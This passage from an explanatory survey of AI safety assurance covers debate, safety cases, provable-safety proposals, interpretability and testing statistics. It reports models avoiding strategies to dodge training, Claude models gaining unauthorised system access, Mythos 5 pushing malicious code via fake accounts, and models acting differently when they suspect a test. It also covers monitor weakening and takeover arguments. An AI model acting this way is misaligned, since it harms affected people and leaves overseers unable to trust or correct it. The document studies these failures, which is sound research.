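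Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle in debate. Once both debaters are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and lying could then start winning debates again. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. They found no clear sign of any, although comparing versions so close together could miss a slow cycle.

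Training can also stop too early. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries, so a winning argument that Bob would use once in a billion debates will probably never appear in a million. A model could also deliberately avoid some arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In either case, the debaters may seem to have converged even though a better strategy exists.

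### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sets out what such an argument would need. It concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The table simplifies the sketch's main steps.

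| Claim | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an honest equilibrium | A proof |
| Training has settled | Measurements showing that further training brings little gain |
| It has settled at the right equilibrium | Evidence that the models aren't avoiding better strategies, which nobody yet knows how to get |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof |
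| Examining every possible argument would give true answers | Theoretical arguments and tests of human judges |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training during use |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of what the agent could do |

The proofs therefore cover the game, while the claims about training and human judgement need other evidence. Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence that training can find the right equilibrium. Efficient methods for finding equilibria exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, which is impossible for a language model. They call their view that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. As one test, they propose freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been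 avoiding better strategies. They also leave blank the space for evidence that the arguments would be stable.

Even a perfectly played debate could give a false answer if people make systematic mistakes. Alice might also use the same word with different meanings in different subclaims, and prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

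*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides a system's design from the start rather than only justifying it afterwards. The objection seems less serious for this sketch, which specifies how to train and confine the agent before anyone builds it.

A more serious limit is that the sketch would establish only a low error rate. Suppose at most 0.1% of the agent's actions are bad and it takes 10,000 actions before its computers are reset. That allows about ten bad actions on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent is unlikely to succeed, but if it takes only one, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably need only one.

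## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

The theorems about debate cover only the game, but some researchers want proofs that cover the effects an AI system has on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several such proposals under one definition. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
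2. A safety specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

The certificate may be a proof that covers every case, or a limit on the chance of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous systems need safety guarantees because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports the need for theory more than the need for proof. Engineers made bridges safer by using tested theories and generous safety margins, without proving that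 a real bridge would never fall.

### A water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a water tank. Once a minute it reads the water level, h, and decides how much water to add. The world model has to describe how the level changes:

new h = h + u − w

Here u is the rise from pumping, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5 metres, and w is the fall from customers' use. Nobody knows w in advance, but the engineers assume it is always between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The specification is that the level must always stay between 2 and 8 metres.

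The verifier has to show that no allowed pattern of use can push the level out of this range. One way is to calculate limits on the network's output for every possible level, as researchers do when they certify image classifiers. An easier way is to put a simple monitor between the network and the pump, which accepts the network's choice only if

2.3 − h ≤ u ≤ 8.1 − h

The network's choice of how much to add to the tank passes the test if the level would stay at 2 metres or more even if customers use 0.3 metres, and at 8 or less even if they use only 0.1. If the choice fails, a backup rule adds 0.3 metres when the level is below 5 and nothing otherwise. Under the backup rule, a level between 2 and 5 leads to one between 2 and 5.2, and a level between 5 and 8 leads to one between 4.7 and 7.9. A tank that starts in the safe range therefore stays there as long as customers use between 0.1 and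 0.3 metres at each step.

This proof holds however badly the network behaves, just as clipping protects privacy whatever a network learns, but it covers only the model of the tank. If a pipe bursts and w rises to 0.6, the level falls by at least 0.1 metres a minute even with the pump at full power. If the sensor reads 0.2 metres too high, the monitor can let a true level of 2 metres drop to 1.8. Engineers can allow for sensor errors by adding them to the model and tightening the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. The specification can also leave out something important. This one doesn't mention contamination, so a tank of contaminated water at 5 metres satisfies it.

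If the chance that the world model used in a safety proof is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability for a year is only about 59%. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.95%, but years of observation would not be enough to establish so small an ε.

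### Modelling people and defining harm

Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft and self-driving car controllers. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers will often need machine learning to produce the model. A language model might write it as a program that experts can inspect, or a network might learn a range of possible models and weight them by how well they fit the data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists verifiable world models as a research goal, but notes that models soundly derived from physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

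Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case, as the tank's model does with water use. This gets difficult when the set is large. Someone who asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might want to avoid making a poisonous gas or to make one. If the model allows for both, the verifier would have to reject almost any useful answer.

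Specifications also get harder to write as systems become more general. The paper ranks them from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. The tank's specification is at level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, and the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would remove the need for that prediction, but nobody has a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

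In some cases, a narrower rule can replace a general definition of harm, such as a limit on the toxicity of molecules suggested by a medical research system. But such a rule might fail as reward models do when a system is optimized too heavily against them. Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this risk by using only specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a controller that must keep a tank's level within a set range gains nothing by pushing further once the level is in range, whereas a language model trained against a reward model can usually score higher. This removes some of the incentive to exploit a flawed rule, but an AI system with other goals could still exploit its gaps.

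### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claimed that proof is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would not run any powerful program without such a proof. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

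The main argument for these proposals is that even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". Checking a proof also takes little compute, and the person checking doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it.

Some proponents of safety proofs expect that most of the programs proved safe would not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. *The Singapore Consensus* points out that a physicist could typically program a method for steering a rocket, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Much of what neural networks do well may be similarly hard to program by hand, so doing without them could mean giving up a lot.

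Some of the specifications that Tegmark and Omohundro want are fairly easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A safety specification for a machine that synthesizes DNA is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. A machine could perfectly enforce a list of banned sequences and still produce a dangerous one that nobody had thought to ban.

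### Whether the model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that claims about the physical world can only be as good as the approximations behind them. Even perfect laws of physics would not be enough, because a prediction also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail. He also pointed out that a certificate cannot show whether someone has since tampered with the machine.

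The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant if physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Their answer is weaker on starting conditions, which they say must come from data, with cautious allowances for error.

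Supporters of these proposals also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage over tests with unstated assumptions, although explicit assumptions can still be false.

Proponents also reply that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that good enough world models are possible. But an AI system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The system's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that nobody can read. So the critics are right about general-purpose systems for now, but the tank example shows that the approach can work when a system has few ways to affect the world and engineers understand all of them.

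### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became the first director of a programme to put these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In April 2025, ARIA described the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", much like the monitor on the tank.

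In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because AI was progressing so rapidly that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default" (ARIA, 2025). It redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, but says events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can download a similar model and run it without one.

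Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that large groups of AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

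Software is a sensible place to start because a model of a program can be much more exact than a model of a city. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But the new plan mostly aims to prove that what AI produces is correct. A verified program can limit the damage an AI system does, but verifying it doesn't prove that the AI system itself is safe.

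### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for a method between a proof and a test. Its researchers use "heuristic arguments" to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, without proving the estimate is right. The central idea, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022, is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

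For example, suppose a network does something disastrous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a million. If the signals are assumed to be unrelated, the estimated rate of disaster is one input in a trillion. Learning that both respond to the same feature of the input could raise the estimate to one in a million. A test on 100,000 random inputs would probably find no disasters in either case, so it would not show which estimate was right. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof because one new fact can make it a million times higher, whereas no new fact can overturn a correct proof.

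In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small transformers produce particular tokens on random inputs, including some tokens produced only about once in a billion tries. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did better than plain sampling, which usually finds no examples of anything so rare. Importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias, did better still.

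In late 2025 ARC made it its main goal to find methods that use a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is harder for trained networks than for networks with random parameters, because training creates structure that the method has to find. In early 2026 Hilton reported that the largest trained network ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that a serious attempt to understand one with 432 had failed. For language models with billions of parameters, some form of sampling is still the only practical choice.

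### A change of direction in interpretability

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on interpretability research, the study of mechanisms inside networks, to turn what networks have learned into readable programs. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

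The change is also a response to the models' growing abilities. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding networks. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network, made sense to the people who studied them. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements make at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers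 can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a safety guarantee would still need a proof about what the neurons can do together, in addition to an explanation of what each one responds to.

### Linear programming and AI-made proofs

AI has recently made proofs much easier to obtain, and linear programming illustrates what this does and doesn't change. In a linear program, the goal is to maximize or minimize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. For example, a factory might earn 3x + 2y from making x units of one product and y units of another, where x can be at most 3, x + y can be at most 4, and neither quantity can be negative. The allowed choices form a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and one of the corners is always a best choice.

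The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner as long as the value improves. Here it can go from (0, 0), worth 0, to (3, 0), worth 9, and then to (3, 1), worth 11. Both neighbouring corners are worth less, so it stops. Large problems have far too many corners to check, but in practice the method usually visits very few.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which Dantzig's version of the simplex method visits every corner. With 50 variables, that takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. According to Kukharenko (2025), researchers have found cases that take exponentially many steps for every known version of the method. Companies kept using it because it didn't take nearly so long on their own problems.

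In 2001, 54 years after the simplex method was introduced, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained much of the difference between its worst-case and practical performance. Their approach, smoothed analysis, takes any problem, however hard, and adds a little random noise to its numbers. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that the average number of steps then grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of one divided by the noise. Small random changes therefore eliminate the bad cases. Klee and Minty's theorem was correct, but it was a poor guide to problems with numbers measured in the real world.

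The related polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a path along the edges connects any two corners, with a length that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If it were false, no rule for choosing edges could make the traditional simplex method fast on every problem. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that an open online collaboration he led in 2010 did not settle the question. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof, along with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The size of the problem limits the number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes, however many digits the numbers have.

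In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and strongly polynomial linear programming the two big open problems in optimisation, but expects the disproof of the conjecture to have little practical effect. The smallest counterexample has so many dimensions that writing the number down would take ten billion billion digits. More importantly, real simplex programs don't follow the edges of the feasible region exactly. They use many tricks, including small changes to the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version with such changes runs in polynomial time. Together with the disproof, that result proves that changing the constraints helps.

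The new algorithm may not change practice either. The ellipsoid method was proved to run in polynomial time in 1979, when the simplex method had no such guarantee, but it was much slower than simplex on real problems.

AI is producing proofs faster than people can read them. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 188 AI-made papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields as of 7 October. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a computer-checked version "could have issues". Huiberts accepted the Hirsch disproof without reading it because the proof checker Lean had verified it. A safety proof written by an AI system that nobody fully trusts would need this kind of computer check too.

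In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described writing verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps in their plan. AI is making both much easier. The specification, which they wanted people to keep control of, has not become easier to write in the same way. Nobody has stated exactly what it means for a chatbot to be harmless, whereas the Hirsch conjecture had an exact statement before any AI system worked on it.

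Ammann points out that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. Suppose an engineer specifies only that the water must never rise above 8 metres. An AI system could supply a controller that never turns on the pump, with a valid proof, and the proof checker would accept it even though the tank would run dry. ARIA is funding tools that help people find such gaps by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It is also interested in monitors that check whether a system's surroundings still match the model. For the tank, this could be a flow meter that raises an alarm when water leaves faster than 0.3 metres a minute.

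## What testing can show without a theory

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe, so developers mostly test it in many situations and watch for failures. If they find none, simple statistics can show how strong that evidence of safety is, but the statistics rest on assumptions that often don't hold for advanced AI systems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

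The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would get through 30,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the tested system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often people use the system and what a failure does. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, that rate allows 100,000 failures a day.

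Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for the software that keeps an airliner flying is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for a thousand running at once. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show this.

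They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only about once in 33 million hours. But testing whether the failures are independent would take far too long, because joint failures would be so rare. There was also evidence against independence from a 1986 experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than expected if failures were independent.

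### What prior knowledge adds

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a reasonable person should believe after testing finds no failures. If someone initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then after n trials without a failure, they should see only about a 50% chance of another n without one, and about a 9% chance of another 10n. A person can be confident of extreme reliability after a realistic amount of testing only if they were nearly as confident beforehand.

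Suppose engineers are 90% sure from a program's design that it cannot fail, and think that if it can, it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the chance that it is faulty drops from 10% to 0.55%. If the suspected fault would instead cause a failure once in a million uses, the same trials lower the chance only to 9.97%. Testing is good at finding common faults, but confidence about rare ones has to come from other evidence.

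A theory can also let testers learn more from each trial. Engineers who load a bridge with 100 tonnes learn about every lighter load too, because they know that stress grows with weight. Nobody has found a similar ordering for prompts, and a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the request is reworded.

### Failures that come in clusters

A test with 30,000 trials might consist of 100 prompts run 300 times each. If the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the test is closer to 100 independent trials, and finding no failures bounds the failure rate at 3%, not 0.01%. Failures in deployment aren't independent either. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others, and users share such prompts.

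Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, including one that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

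Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when they can reach outside systems. All four cases came from tests that one partner had built. An automated first pass flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review, so most of the others probably gave the model no chance to fail in this way. The missed case also shows that a clean record depends on how well people search for failures. If a search finds only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials doubles to 6/n.

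### Conditions that differ from ordinary use

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

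If the 43 runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. This range doesn't apply to ordinary users, who cannot switch the safeguards off. Millions of harmless conversations with ordinary users are also weak evidence of what the model will do with more freedom. The rule of three applies only to further trials of the same kind, and developers keep giving models longer tasks and wider access.

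### Models that recognise a test

The statistics are also valid only if a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road.

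A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, an ability called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This figure doesn't show that the model would behave worse if it didn't suspect a test. A model can notice that a situation looks like a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which Anthropic's published constitution for Claude calls for. The figure also doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from real use, since it might suspect a test just as often with real users.

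A clean result proves less when the model recognises that it is being tested in 96% of trials. In 3,000 clean trials, it would have been unsuspecting in only about 120. By the rule of three, those 120 trials put an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate of an unsuspecting model, compared with 0.1% if it had been unsuspecting in all 3,000. Even 2.5% may be too low, because the 120 trials may not be typical and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

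We still need to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of real conversations, it will misbehave in about 0.3% of tests and 4.5% of conversations. If it misbehaved at the same rate whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicion would not distort the test results.

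In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. This measure is stricter than the one behind the 96%, which counted cases where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. But as cheema points out, it still doesn't show how much the choices changed or in which direction.

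Researchers can directly measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by interfering with the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw more misaligned behaviour in some cases. This is a reason to take test awareness seriously, but the size of the effect may differ for each new model.

When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to replay the hacking exercise, in which the people targeted had been real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.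 Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Counting attacks can't settle this, because either one would reduce them.

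Monitoring models in real use avoids some of these problems. Developers commonly have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### METR's review and evidence that expires

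Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in its previous report. To support this rating, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models. It also thought its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and it expected monitoring to stop many of the harmful things a misaligned model might try. The report listed reasons it might be wrong, including sudden changes as models grow and more evaluation awareness than Anthropic had detected.

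In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

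The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but removed nothing. Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The reviewers had not had that access.

Limited capabilities can be a strong argument that a model is safe. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its goals hardly matter, and nobody needs a theory of how training shaped them. But the argument fails once a model is capable enough to carry out such a plan, and developers can't tell far in advance when that will happen, because forecasts of a model's loss don't show which abilities it will have.

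Anthropic dealt with part of this problem in 2025 by claiming that its assessment also covered future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The assessment stops applying when a model falls outside that scope, but someone still has to measure whether each new model does, and this is getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

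METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate AI research, show how narrow the gap has become. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, with much more access to private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

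Experience with earlier models also provides limited statistical evidence. If each new model carried the same independent risk of catastrophe, ten releases without one would rule out only a risk above 26% per release, at 95% confidence. To claim a lower risk, a developer needs another reason to expect the next model to be safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. Cotra also worries that plans for outside auditors are premature while companies make few standardised claims that auditors could check.

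### The argument that the first failure may be the last

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is unacceptable for developers to grow AI systems through training without understanding the result. They say the field is at the stage of alchemy, and that the work should therefore stop. Rahimi also called the field alchemy in 2017, but he was asking for better experiments.

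Some advocates of an international halt to AI development accept that an immature field can learn from its mistakes, as long as people survive them. They worry about a change in conditions that no test can reproduce. They argue that developers can only test a system safely while it is too weak to overpower them. The first system strong enough to do so will face a choice that no earlier system really had, and methods that worked on weaker systems will have to work on it the first time. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They call for a halt because they expect a failure to kill everyone.

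Supporters of gradual deployment doubt that the development of advanced AI has a single decisive moment. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes it as a continuous series of steps and says the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing a system lets developers see how people use and misuse it while the stakes are lower.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and dangerous industries demand evidence before they adopt anything. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to. A tendency to seize resources would probably show up in minor jobs, long before anyone gave the system an important one. Meanwhile, people can limit the damage with familiar tools such as audits, restricted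 permissions and automatic shut-offs.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that practice on weak systems teaches developers to fix the failures of weak systems. They argue that, however small the steps, one of them takes a system from being unable to overpower its overseers to being able to. Gradualists answer that when steps are small, each system closely resembles one people already have experience with, and that other safeguards remain in place if one fails.

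The incidents of 2026 support parts of both arguments. The gradualists were right that failures would appear while they were still survivable, and developers responded. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. But the failures in the hacking exercises happened during testing, before anyone had decided to trust the models with an important job, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on such decisions. In its risk report, Anthropic also considers catastrophe from outside customers' use unlikely compared with catastrophe from use inside the company, where slow adoption by the wider economy gives no protection.

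Gradual deployment is a good way to deal with failures that people can notice and survive. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clean record offers little reassurance about failures that only stronger systems can cause. But this shows only that testing can't rule out a disaster. Their much stronger conclusion, that disaster is nearly certain, requires an argument that safety methods will stop working on stronger systems, and the test record can't provide that either. For example, ten safe releases are consistent with both a zero risk per release and a 20% risk.

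### Boilers, aircraft and medicines

Other fields made dangerous technology much safer before they fully understood it. Steam boilers often exploded in the early nineteenth century. In 1852 an American law required inspectors to test steamboat boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that burst during the test did far less damage than one full of steam. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, with a safety factor of five.

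This required a little theory, though not thermodynamics. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly pressure × radius / thickness. With a pressure of 1 megapascal, a radius of 0.8 metres and a wall 10 millimetres thick, the stress is 80 megapascals. A steel that tears at 400 megapascals then gives the required factor of five. The margin covers rust, bad rivets and other things the formula leaves out.

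Aviation relied more on learning from accidents, and one lesson was that tests can mislead. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, although a test section of the cabin had survived around 18,000 simulated flights. Engineers had previously subjected that section to very high pressure, which strengthened the metal around its weak points and made the test result misleading.

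People can learn as much from near misses as from accidents if they hear about them. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction to begin their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots of any airline could report such events with some protection from punishment.

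In medicine, a treatment can be shown to be reasonably safe before anyone knows how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane explained its mechanism. New drugs now go through trials on dozens, then hundreds, then often thousands of people. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it may not be zero, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Each stage also has to be run carefully. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers received a new antibody in quick succession, at 1/500 of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure. Regulators have since asked researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others.

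### Which practices carry over to AI

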